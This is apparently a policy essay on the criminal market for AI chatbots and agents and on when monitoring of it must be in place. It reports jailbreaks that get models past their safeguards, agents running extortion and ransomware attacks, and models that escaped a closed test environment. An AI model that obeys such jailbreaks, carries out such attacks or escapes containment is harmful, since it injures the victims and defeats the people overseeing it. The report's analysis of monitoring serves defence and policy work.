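Other criminals buy or swap jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted no more than a week.

Sellers advertise criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as able to answer anything. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), most sellers resell access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak added, or to an open-weight model that somebody has adapted, rather than building their own. The creator of the original WormGPT shut it down in August 2023, but others still use the name. ReliaQuest saw subscriptions to one copycat for $15 or $50 a month.

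Criminals can also download open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed. Some forums have whole threads that rank them.

Offers of agent tools are harder to find and to judge. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an April 2026 advert for a Claude-connected version of Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling hacked computers. Sophos had not tested the tool and thought such features mainly add convenience. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more criminals trying to hire or partner with AI specialists.

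### When the trade began

WormGPT made the news on 13 July 2023, when the security company SlashNext published a report on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023). SC Media's *Crimeware tool WormGPT* says its promoters had started advertising on forums in June. Hughes and colleagues quote an earlier advert, from the first quarter of 2023, for an unnamed alternative to ChatGPT that would do "all sorts of illegal stuff". But they altered their quotations to protect forum users and dated this one only to the quarter, so June 2023 is the safer starting point.

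WormGPT's founder was also careless, and he was identified much sooner than Silk Road's, who stayed unidentified for more than two years. On 8 August 2023, two months after the forum adverts began, Krebs on Security (2023) published an interview with Morais, a recent graduate of a Portuguese polytechnic and one of WormGPT's makers. He told Krebs "I'm an open book" and said that about 200 customers had paid and that other programmers had done most of the work.

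But WormGPT was a chatbot, and the trade in agents started later. In March 2025 a programmer on Dread offered to build hacking AIs and listed agents among his skills. On 9 May a seller on Exploit advertised software that could phone victims, talk with them in several languages and, for example, get them to reveal a one-time password. If it worked as described, no human caller was needed. Dupont and colleagues quote both adverts, but they collected nothing from before January 2025, so there may have been earlier ones.

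Serious harm followed within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to run an extortion campaign. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) says that the agent carried out nearly the whole operation against at least 17 organisations, and that ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

| Possible starting point | Date | Months to December 2026 | What it dates |
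|---|---|---|---|
| Advert for an unnamed criminal chatbot | January to March 2023 | 45 to 47 | Trade in criminal AI, on thin evidence |
| WormGPT adverts on forums | June 2023 | 42 | Trade in criminal AI |
| Advert for software that phones victims | May 2025 | 19 | Trade in agents |
| Anthropic's report on extortion | August 2025 | 16 | Serious harm from agents |
| Molt Road opens | End of January 2026 | 11 | A marketplace for agents, mostly a demonstration |

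The market for AI agent misuse began in May 2025 and the market for criminal AI as a whole in June 2023, if each is counted from its first public post or sale. June 2023 is also a reasonable start date for agents, because the same forums and account sellers serve customers in both markets.

### Molt Road was mostly a demonstration

Molt Road was a website where AI agents could register, trade services and earn a reputation while people watched. According to *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), the site's creator described it as "Silk Road but for agents". Archived copies show categories such as contraband, weapons and documents. The site listed forged login credentials and leaked training data.

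The market seems to have hosted little or no real crime. The credits were fake at first, the creator presented the listings as roleplay, and only dozens of agents took part. Cardiet, who works for the security company Vectra AI, gives no example of an agent delivering genuine stolen data. Within days, categories with names like "consulting" and "development" had replaced the illegal ones.

Some real value may briefly have been at stake on Molt Road. Its creator discussed moving to real payments, and on 8 February a post reported a flaw that let tokens leave the site's treasury without a proper record. The losses appeared to be small. The next day the creator relaunched the site as a game about collecting items, with no tokens or payments.

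Molt Road is therefore a poor starting point for measuring a criminal trade, but it shows how quickly an early record can disappear. The original site lasted less than two weeks. Weekly copies, which were frequent enough for most darknet markets, might have captured the illegal categories once or not at all.

### Who can observe what

The newsletter Attack Surface AI reviews the sources of evidence on how attackers use AI. The table groups them into five.

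| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and chat groups | Prices, demand, sellers' nicknames and users' opinions | Anyone who can join, and companies with archives | A move to private channels |
| Incident forensics | How one attack worked, and sometimes what the attacker asked for | The victim and the investigators it hires | Agents that leave fewer signs, and victims who keep attacks secret |
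| Provider logs | Users' requests and the model's responses | The AI company | A move to open-weight models |
| Public hacking tools | Methods that anyone can use | Anyone | Developers who stop publishing their tools |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under test conditions | AI companies, governments and testing organisations | Models that outgrow the tests, and unpublished results |

Only forums and public tools are open to outsiders without permission. For the other three, a monitoring programme needs agreements with the companies or governments that hold the data, which take time to negotiate.

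### Forum users talk about AI, but not very much

Three academic teams have measured what criminals write about AI. They used different forums and methods.

| Study | Forums and period | Material | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, January to July 2025 | 163 threads with 2,264 messages, all chosen because they discuss AI | 27 criminal AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice |
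| Hughes and colleagues | Forums open to anyone, November 2022 to December 2025 | 97,895 threads from a keyword search, of which the researchers coded 3,203 | No AI topic reached more than 100 threads in a month |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine fraud communities on Dread, February 2018 to January 2026 | 373,024 posts and comments | 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contain an AI term |

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how far the subject has spread. Of the 1,102 mentions, 83 date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 1,019 from after it. One hacking community produced 62% of them. Posts about AI drew no more comments there than other posts, which suggests that its members had got used to the subject. In stolen-card communities, where AI was still new, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, and other posts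 drew four.

A word search misses people who use AI without mentioning it. The search terms included product names such as ChatGPT and Claude but no word for agents, so the 0.30% figure gives little information about agents in particular.

Dupont and colleagues concluded from a close reading of forum threads that criminals were still at an "experimental curiosity stage". They used an AI-assisted search tool from Flare, a security company that employs one of the researchers, to find 12,707 threads, and discarded nearly all of them as irrelevant. Users discussed legal products more than criminal ones, and many doubted that AI was much use for hacking. The sample included threads from Exploit, XSS and RAMP, so these doubts were not confined to beginners' forums. But the sample ended in July 2025, before the extortion case became public.

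Hughes and colleagues, using more recent data up to the end of 2025, found that AI mainly helped people who could already program, while beginners got little out of it and went on using ready-made scripts. Criminals had more success with AI in businesses that already relied on automation, such as social media bots, spam websites and romance scams. They found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services.

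The researchers then added threads up to 10 July 2026. Forum users had begun to adopt Claude widely for coding in January, at about the same time as ordinary software companies. Forum users also discussed agents more than before, though mostly for dull administrative tasks and for running bots. Ben Collier, one of the researchers, summed up the message to industry as "don't panic yet" in a University of Edinburgh statement in May. He saw a more immediate danger in companies adopting poorly secured AI systems that criminals can attack.

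Security companies' reviews of forums show a similarly slow change. Sophos found a lot of scepticism about AI in November 2023. A year later, it found that a handful of criminals were starting to use AI for tasks such as spamming. In its 2026 review, Sophos still thought that only a limited number of criminals used generative AI for deception. TRM Labs found that buyers on darknet drug markets warn one another against sites that look AI-made, because they associate such sites with poor security.

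TRM Labs also publishes an index of AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime. The index rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. It combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced the use is, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of crimes involve AI. Scams scored highest, which fits what Hughes and colleagues saw on forums.

Some other figures from outside the forums are more doubtful. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly debunked that claim.

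### JadePuffer and the files attackers leave behind

In early July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, which it called the first documented ransomware attack by an agent. According to TRM Labs, the attacker got in through a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent then explored the network, stole passwords, moved between machines and encrypted data without a person directing the technical steps. At one point it rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*.

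The attack failed as extortion in at least one respect, because the victim had no reliable way to pay. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the model may have made up the bitcoin address in the ransom demand. He also said that the attack had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. Axios reports that the agent negotiated with the victim, but TRM Labs says the operation lacked the negotiation and payment systems that human gangs set up.

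An invented address would also leave investigators with no payments to trace, though a more competent attacker would presumably correct that mistake.

However, agents can leave other traces. Coding agents such as Claude Code store prompt logs on users' computers, which record what the users asked for, often in plain language. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, collected such logs. One user, who understood little about programming, was building software to flood websites with traffic and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

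Another attacker had written standing instructions for an agent that helped steal passwords and access keys. The instructions included a note that the user spoke French to the agent by voice, and his working notes were also in French, so Talos concluded with medium confidence that he was a French speaker. A third person was using AI to run a bulk email operation from a web domain with a bad reputation. The domain's registration details led back to a site that had harvested people's address books between 2009 and 2011. As with the administrator of The Gentlemen, a new operation was linked to traces many years old.

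Investigators can learn more about a person's intentions from a prompt log than from a forum post, because the writer is explaining a plan rather than advertising to strangers. But they can read the log only if they get access to the computer or find a copy on an exposed server. Attack Surface AI describes two such cases. The company Gambit Security recovered an attacker's Claude Code files from his private servers, and Check Point Research watched the systems on which someone was developing malware called VoidLink. Researchers also told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers leave their servers exposed or leave prompts in their malware.

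Forensic evidence also reveals some of the most capable users, whom an observer reading only forums would miss. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible forum account of anyone using AI to find a new software vulnerability. But Talos found skilled users collecting previously unknown flaws to report or sell. According to TRM Labs, Google's threat researchers have also documented an attacker using such a flaw, with attack code that the researchers believe AI helped to write.

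This source is incomplete because many victims don't report attacks. Attack Surface AI cites a US Department of Justice estimate that people report only 15% of cybercrime to the police. Many victims also never investigate an attack closely enough to find out whether AI was involved.

### AI companies see the most, for now

Provider logs are the most detailed of these sources. According to Attack Surface AI, Anthropic's logs exposed the first large state-backed hacking campaign that used AI. Anthropic has also used its logs to build a database of attackers' methods. Google compares requests to its Gemini models with malware from real incidents, so its researchers can sometimes see both an attacker's requests and the malware used in the attack.

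Many criminals keep using OpenAI's and Anthropic's services even though they know the companies are watching. Dupont and colleagues found that forum users warned one another that both companies cooperate with the police. One member of the XSS forum advised treating every new chat as though "you have been summoned to the police station".

The trade in accounts makes the logs less useful for identifying people. If a criminal buys a stolen account, the name and payment card on it belong to the victim. The company can still learn what the criminal did and warn others, but it may need other records to identify them.

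The evidence conflicts on whether criminals are leaving hosted models. ReliaQuest sees a growing preference for open-weight models without safeguards, because these models are predictable and private. Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, since running an open-weight model takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Both can be right if it is mainly the more skilled criminals who are leaving. The hosted models' logs would then no longer cover the criminals who matter most, even though the number of suspicious accounts would barely change.

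Many people have stayed on hosted services because commercial models perform better than the open-weight models they could run themselves. In June 2025 a member of XSS wrote that a model on a home computer would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial one. A year later, Axios reported that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones.

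Stricter safeguards could also drive attackers away from hosted models. Attack Surface AI expects this to happen if the restrictions make attacks impossible. ReliaQuest thinks safeguards are still worthwhile because they push criminals towards weaker models. Talos found that most of the users whose files it recovered had persuaded the models to comply, which is bad for their victims but keeps the requests in the logs. An AI company that tightens its safeguards may therefore prevent some crime but no longer be able to observe the people who would have committed it.

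The companies also decide what to publish, and none has an obvious commercial reason to disclose how criminals use its products. Each sees only its own users. Attack Surface AI proposes a public exchange where AI companies, cloud services and others would pool signs of misuse by agents.

### Tests and public tools give early warning

Anyone can download and examine public hacking agents such as HexStrike-AI, which are meant for security testing but have been used by criminals in real attacks. These tools show the minimum that attackers can do, since skilled attackers may have better ones. Developers may release fewer of them because they worry about misuse, and HexStrike-AI's maker has already withheld parts of the tool.

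Capability tests show what a model can do before criminals are known to have done it. In one kind of test, the model tries to break into a practice network called a cyber range. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the best models could already complete every step of two ranges on some attempts, according to Attack Surface AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had a third range that no model had solved. Test designers are struggling to make new tests as fast as models solve the old ones.

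Talos describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. During an approved test with relaxed safeguards, AI models escaped from their closed environment, linked several real vulnerabilities and broke into working systems. The incident involved no criminals, but it shows that agents can carry out complex attacks. Neither the incident nor the cyber ranges can show how many criminals are trying to use agents this way. A monitoring programme could use such results to decide what to look for on forums and in logs.

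### How AI differs from the older trades

AI companies hold records that nobody had in the early years of carding. The Secret Service needed an informant, a court's permission and its own network to log what Shadowcrew's members wrote. An AI company can log a criminal's requests from the first day he uses its service, even if he never posts on a forum. Those records are useful only if the company recognises the misuse or keeps the logs long enough for someone else to do so.

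Open-weight models remove that advantage, and infiltration cannot replace it. An FBI agent could talk his way into DarkMarket, but when a criminal runs a model on his own computer, there are no members or administrator to win over. Investigators may still find files on the machine, as they found chats on Ulbricht's laptop, but only after they have identified a suspect or found his server.

Capable agents could also reduce public advertising, since a criminal who needs fewer partners has less reason to recruit strangers. In the JadePuffer attack, one attacker and an agent did work that ransomware groups usually divide among several people. But a single flawed attack is weak evidence that this change has begun. Sophos still sees criminals advertising for AI specialists, and Exploit's administrators opened an AI section in March 2025 because members asked for one.

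Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, forums would be full of new tools and guides for sale. This argument is good when applied to tools that help with one part of a crime, because their makers can earn money by selling them to many people. It is weaker for an agent that can carry out a whole attack, since its owner might earn more by using it secretly than by selling it. The lack of a busy market for such agents is therefore only moderate evidence that few criminals have them.

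Criminals still need other people to get paid. TRM Labs has seen no use of AI to launder ransoms on the blockchain. The harder step is turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which requires passing identity checks or using money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. Sellers of AI-made identity documents already compete for this business on forums. Sundriyal and colleagues found little interest in AI in this part of the trade, with only five of their 1,102 mentions in the money laundering community and three in the one about banks. A criminal who can carry out an attack alone may still have to find strangers to help with the money, so adverts for those services may stay public even if recruitment for attacks does not.

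## Setting the date by which monitoring must work

A monitoring programme that begins after outsiders have lost their view has little left to record. Planners therefore have to work backwards from the end of the observation window:

decision date = start date + window length − months of observation needed − lead time

The start date is the month of the first public post or sale. Leaving out the lead time gives the date by which monitoring must be running.

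The table below allows 12 months for observation and 12 for lead time. A year of observation would have been enough on Silk Road, where both posts that identified Ross Ulbricht appeared within nine months. The table uses the lengths of the two windows that have ended, 41 months for carding and 72 for ransomware recruitment.

| Start of the trade in AI misuse | Decide by (41 months) | Running by (41 months) | Decide by (72 months) | Running by (72 months) |
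|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: WormGPT reaches the news | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| May 2025: advert for software that phones victims | October 2026 | October 2027 | May 2029 | May 2030 |
| August 2025: Anthropic reports an extortion campaign | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2029 | August 2030 |
| February 2026: Molt Road's first full month | July 2027 | July 2028 | February 2030 | February 2031 |

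The start date affects the decision date as much as the length of the window does. The earliest and latest starts are 31 months apart, and the two windows differ in length by 31 months, so the earliest start with the longer window and the latest start with the shorter one both give a decision date of July 2027. Planners who choose the start after seeing the table can get almost any date they want.

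If the window opens with the first public post or sale, it opened for agents in May 2025. The August 2025 row counts from serious harm instead, and Molt Road was mostly a demonstration. With the shorter window, monitoring must work by October 2027. If building it takes twelve months, the decision was due in October 2026. A programme approved in December 2026 could still meet the deadline, but only if it were built in ten months.

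The date in the first row, December 2026, is 41 months after July 2023. It has already passed, and sellers still advertise criminal AI openly. This doesn't quite refute the 41-month figure, which is how long outsiders could identify card sellers from public posts. Nobody has measured the same period for sellers of AI tools.

The rule also treats every month of observation as equally useful, although founders make some of their most revealing mistakes in the first few months. Its dates are the latest by which monitoring must work, and starting earlier is better.

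### How long monitoring takes to build

The 12-month lead time is an assumption, and the older cases suggest the true figure depends heavily on what is being built. Even with an informant on Shadowcrew, the Secret Service needed about seven months to begin recording members' traffic. In the Silk Road investigation, a single request to Iceland for traffic data took two to three months.

Existing teams are much faster. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, completed its assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model came out. Its assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, appeared 20 days after the developer released the weights. Similarly, Dupont and colleagues could search 21 forums without building a crawler because the security company Flare had already archived them.

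A lead time of one year is therefore reasonable for a programme that needs new staff and agreements with several companies, but far too long for one that buys access to an existing archive. If the lead time falls to three months, the deadline for starting moves from October 2026 to July 2027.

### Choosing a cautious window

Whether to plan for a window of 41 or 72 months depends on how much worse it is to start monitoring late than early. If monitoring starts a month late, some traces may never be recovered, while starting a month early means paying for staff and storage before they are needed.

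Suppose each month late costs k times as much as a month early. If planners lengthen the planned window by one month, there is some probability F that the true window is shorter than the plan. In that case they pay k more. Otherwise, with probability 1 − F, they save 1. They should keep lengthening the plan until the two balance:

k × F = 1 − F, so F = 1/(1 + k)

F is the quantile to plan for, the share of windows that turn out shorter than planned. If being late is as bad as being early, k is 1 and planners should use the median. If being late is nine times as bad, k is 9 and they should use the 10th percentile, and nine in ten trades would stay open longer than that.

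The right value of k is hard to estimate, but it could easily be large. Silk Road's sellers took in about $183 million over 33 months, or more than $5 million a month. If a small monitoring team cost $100,000 a month and an earlier arrest would have prevented even a fifth of those sales, k would be about 11. The team's cost and the fifth are invented, and drug sales are a poor measure of harm, but k exceeds 9 in this example without extreme assumptions.

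Three cases are too few to estimate the 10th percentile of window length. There is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three windows are longer than the true 10th percentile, so the figure planners need is probably shorter than any in the sample. Planners would need 29 independent cases to be 95% sure that at least one fell below it.

On average, the shortest of three cases falls at the 25th percentile, which is the right one to plan for if being a month late is three times as bad as being a month early (k = 3). Planning for 41 months, the shortest case here, therefore roughly assumes that ratio. Someone who thinks being late is nine times as bad should plan for the 10th percentile, which is less than 41 months, but the histories don't show how much less. If the risk of closure were constant, which is doubtful, the 10th percentile would be about 15 months, and a window that short, counted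 from May 2025, would have closed in August 2026.

### A cross-check that ignores the histories

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how much longer something will last from its present age alone. An observer who arrives at a random moment in its lifetime has a 50% chance of arriving during the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the lifetime has passed and three quarters remain, so the remaining life is three times the present age. At the end, the proportions are reversed, and the remaining life is a third of the present age. There is therefore a 50% chance that the remaining life is between a third of the present age and three times the present age.

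By the same reasoning, a trade that is A months old has an A/(A + m) chance of staying open for at least another m months. A programme approved in December 2026 needs 24 more months, 12 to build it and 12 to observe.

| Start | Age in December 2026 | Window ends, with 50% probability | Chance of a full year's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 41 months | February 2028 to March 2037 | 63% |
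| May 2025 | 19 months | June 2027 to September 2031 | 44% |
| August 2025 | 16 months | May 2027 to December 2030 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 10 months | March 2027 to June 2029 | 29% |

Under this method, a later start gives planners less time, because there is less evidence that a younger trade will last, whereas in the first table a later start gave them more time. Since the two methods disagree, a late start date is not a reason to delay monitoring.

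Under Gott's rule, the remaining life at the cost rule's quantile, 1/(1 + k), is A/k, where A is the trade's current age. For a 19-month-old trade and k of 9, that is about two months, which is much too little time to build anything new.

The rule depends on two assumptions that are not quite true: that December 2026 is a random moment in the trade's life, and that planners know nothing else about how long such trades last. People are asking about AI misuse now because it is growing, which may mean that the trade is near its beginning and has longer left than the rule implies. They might also be asking because of a scandal like the one that made XSS ban ransomware adverts. If applied when each earlier trade was 19 months old, the rule would have been right about carding and ransomware and much too short for darknet markets. Two out of three is about what a 50% range should achieve, but three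 cases are too few to test the rule.

### ThreatDown's six months

*Cybercrime in the age of AI*, which the security company ThreatDown published in July 2026, suggests a much shorter deadline. It predicts that "Mythos-class" models will probably reach criminal marketplaces within six months. The name refers to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

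The prediction is about when criminals will get a particular ability. That could happen long before or after outsiders can no longer observe the markets, so the prediction doesn't estimate the observation window. But it is specific enough to check, and most of the six months have passed.

It has held up well on ability. On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anyone could download the model from 28 August. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their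 simulated tests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its opinion needs support from other sources, and some exists. The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model worked out the flaws from the fixes and compromised six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 worth of computing. GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by the firm Irregular, completing only three of 13 multi-stage attacks, although this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,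 researchers say* (2026).

The part about marketplaces has not come true so far. New criminal chatbots keep appearing, such as MessiahGPT, described in Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (2026), and Luciferus, a subscription service described in Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?*. But sellers can deliver far less than they promise. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study of one such service's leaked source code by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The service ran an ordinary open model from Mistral, instructed to pretend to be an AI without limits, and mostly summarised public articles about security. The automatic scanning and self-altering viruses it advertised did not exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid.

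Criminals may never need to buy a Mythos-class model, since they can download one for free. ThreatDown makes a similar point about GhostGPT, a criminal chatbot that costs $50 a week. Free downloads are worse for monitoring than what was predicted, because they produce no advert, seller or price to record.

Actual harm is harder to establish. Blanco reports the analyst Nathan Lambert's view that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Later that month a wave of critical software flaws became public, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took this "Black October" as the moment when the risks began to materialise. But a newly disclosed flaw is not evidence that a criminal used a downloaded model to exploit it.

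ThreatDown obviously benefits from urgency, because it sells the round-the-clock monitoring and AI-detection tools that it advises companies to buy. It also mentions that its own product caught malware that other products missed. It gives the deadline variously as six months, "a few months" and the end of the year, which makes it easier to claim success. In its conclusion, it states that the report contains no "what ifs", even though the deadline is hypothetical.

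The interest is a reason to check the prediction, but others with different interests expected much the same. ThreatDown cites Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May that Chinese models as capable as Mythos would be broadly available in 6 to 12 months. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that such models were months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

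### The lag between closed and open-weight models

The time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer, is a better guide to the deadline than any single forecast. Until they catch up, anyone who wants the best hacking abilities has to use a service that keeps logs. Afterwards, people can get the same abilities from open-weight models without being monitored.

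The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag by finding the closed model that an open model most closely matches and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

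| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Positive Technologies and ITMO | Open models with closed ones on hacking tasks | 5 to 13 months |
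| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the one below it comes from the study that Kommersant describes. The last row is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and gives the time from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the big jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so by the end of the year, on three new and better-defended networks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

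AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The report is dated 1 December 2026, so if the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model should be able to do the same by April to July 2027. Counting from the models' release dates would give a somewhat earlier estimate.

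If the window in the date rule is a lag of four to seven months, the decision date falls 17 to 20 months before the closed model is released. It would be too late to wait for a dangerous ability to appear and then spend a year building a way to observe it. Monitoring of provider logs therefore has to be permanent, so that it is already running when each new model arrives.

Criminals don't all switch to a new model on the day its weights appear, which leaves some time after release to put monitoring in place. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than an ordinary computer has. Someone who rents a server instead leaves records with the hosting company. Cost is less of an obstacle. One long AISI test run cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

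Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer after a US export order, and they stayed off until the end of the month. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3 because its weights had been released.

### What has to exist first

Monitoring depends on several things that take different lengths of time to set up. The lead times in this table are rough judgements, except the one for the foreign request, which comes from the Silk Road case.

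| Measure | State in late 2026 | Likely lead time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of public forums | Security companies and some researchers hold them | Weeks, using an existing archive | Private deals |
| Retention of provider logs | AI companies keep logs and decide for how long | Months | Models on private computers |
| Legal access | Warrants and subpoenas exist, but foreign requests are slow | Two to three months for one request | Countries that refuse |
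| Sharing between providers | Mostly a proposal | A year or more | Companies that do not join |
| Decoy systems for agents | At the research stage | Months | Attackers who choose victims carefully |

Forum copies should come first. They are cheap to make, need no permission on open sites, and preserve threads that are later deleted, as ransomware threads on XSS were. But if a company owns the only complete copy, the police or a university may have to pay for it, and the company can discard it.

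The older cases suggest that providers should keep records of suspected misuse for at least three years, since investigators found Ulbricht's first posts after about 28 months. ThreatDown also found that other service providers hold useful records. It examined the web code, security settings and address records of four criminal AI shops, including WormGPT. The shops ran on ordinary suppliers such as Cloudflare, Google Cloud and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. A court order to one of these suppliers might identify a seller who has never posted anything careless on a forum.

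The largest gap is in sharing records between AI providers. In early 2026 an attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government organisations, and tried and failed to reach the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey. Each company held only its own part of the record. Attack Surface AI warns that attackers can deliberately split their work between providers, and proposes a public exchange that could reveal when they do. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the US government ordered in June. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, so it would not by itself link the parts of an attack split between providers.

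Decoys are systems that look like worthwhile targets but exist only to record whoever attacks them. No legitimate user has a reason to visit one, so almost every contact is worth examining. They are the only measure here that works equally well when the attacker runs an open-weight model at home, because they record the attack itself. According to Attack Surface AI, decoys designed to attract agents could become a lasting source of detail on attackers' goals and methods. But an agent that can recognise a decoy will avoid it, and the record will rarely contain anyone's name.

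### Privacy, cost and false alarms

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages. Keeping all of these conversations for three years in case some turn out to be criminal would expose millions of innocent users, and a single leak could do more damage than the crimes. These risks are reason enough not to keep everything. A company can instead delete ordinary logs on its normal schedule, keep only those that its systems flag as likely misuse, and require a court order before it links them to a name. It will then lose records of misuse that nobody recognised at the time, including some of the early mistakes that monitoring is meant to catch.

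Public forum posts raise a smaller problem because people chose to publish them under nicknames. But archives of these posts will also contain the details of victims whose data is for sale, and whoever keeps the archives has to protect those details.

False alarms make monitoring difficult at any scale. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it will flag about 100 innocent people and, usually, the one attacker. Forum searches have a similar problem, even on sites full of criminals. Dupont and colleagues kept only about 1.3% of the threads their AI-assisted search found. Security testers add to the false alarms because they ask models for the same things as attackers, and WormGPT is now advertised as a tool for ethical hackers.

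A flag should therefore lead only to human review and longer retention of the log, with no harsher consequence until the review is complete. Review requires trained staff, who are probably the largest cost. False flags also affect k, since a month of early monitoring costs more if it produces a hundred false suspicions for every real one. A programme that begins with forum copies and decoys avoids most of this expense.

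A columnist on Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems instead. The argument is about restricting models, which monitoring doesn't require, but it partly applies to monitoring too. Companies should install security fixes quickly whatever forum users are saying, and monitoring is worth paying for only where its results would change what somebody does, such as whom police investigate or which attacks defenders prepare for. So far there are few results to act on. Positive Technologies and ITMO collected 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks, and only five involved models acting more or less on their own. Some of those five were lawful research or tests.

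### Signs that the date should move

Planners should recalculate the date when the evidence changes, and write down beforehand which changes would count. The most urgent reason to bring the date forward is if forum adverts for AI tools become rarer while victims report as many AI-assisted attacks as before, because the trade is then probably moving out of view. It may also be moving out of view if skilled attackers disappear from provider logs while investigators keep finding their methods.

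Providers would also have less time to observe new abilities if the lag fell below four months, or if a model with GLM-5.3's skills could run on an ordinary laptop. ThreatDown already describes malware that runs a small model on the victim's machine, where no provider can see the requests. The supply of models without safeguards is growing. ThreatDown counted 6,644 of them on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, with about 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads are surely harmless, so the number of new models of this kind is a better sign. That number roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

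Monitors should copy forum threads about AI agents immediately after a spectacular attack, because an administrator who responds by banning the topic would probably delete the old threads too, as XSS did when it banned talk of ransomware.

Other developments would justify more time. Developers of open-weight models might hold back their most capable versions for months instead of two weeks, or closed models might become so much better that serious attackers have to keep using them. If newcomers could still read most sellers' adverts a year after a major scandal, the trade would look more like the drug markets than like carding. Planners could then allow a longer window for studying prices and methods, though they would still need the early posts to identify anyone.
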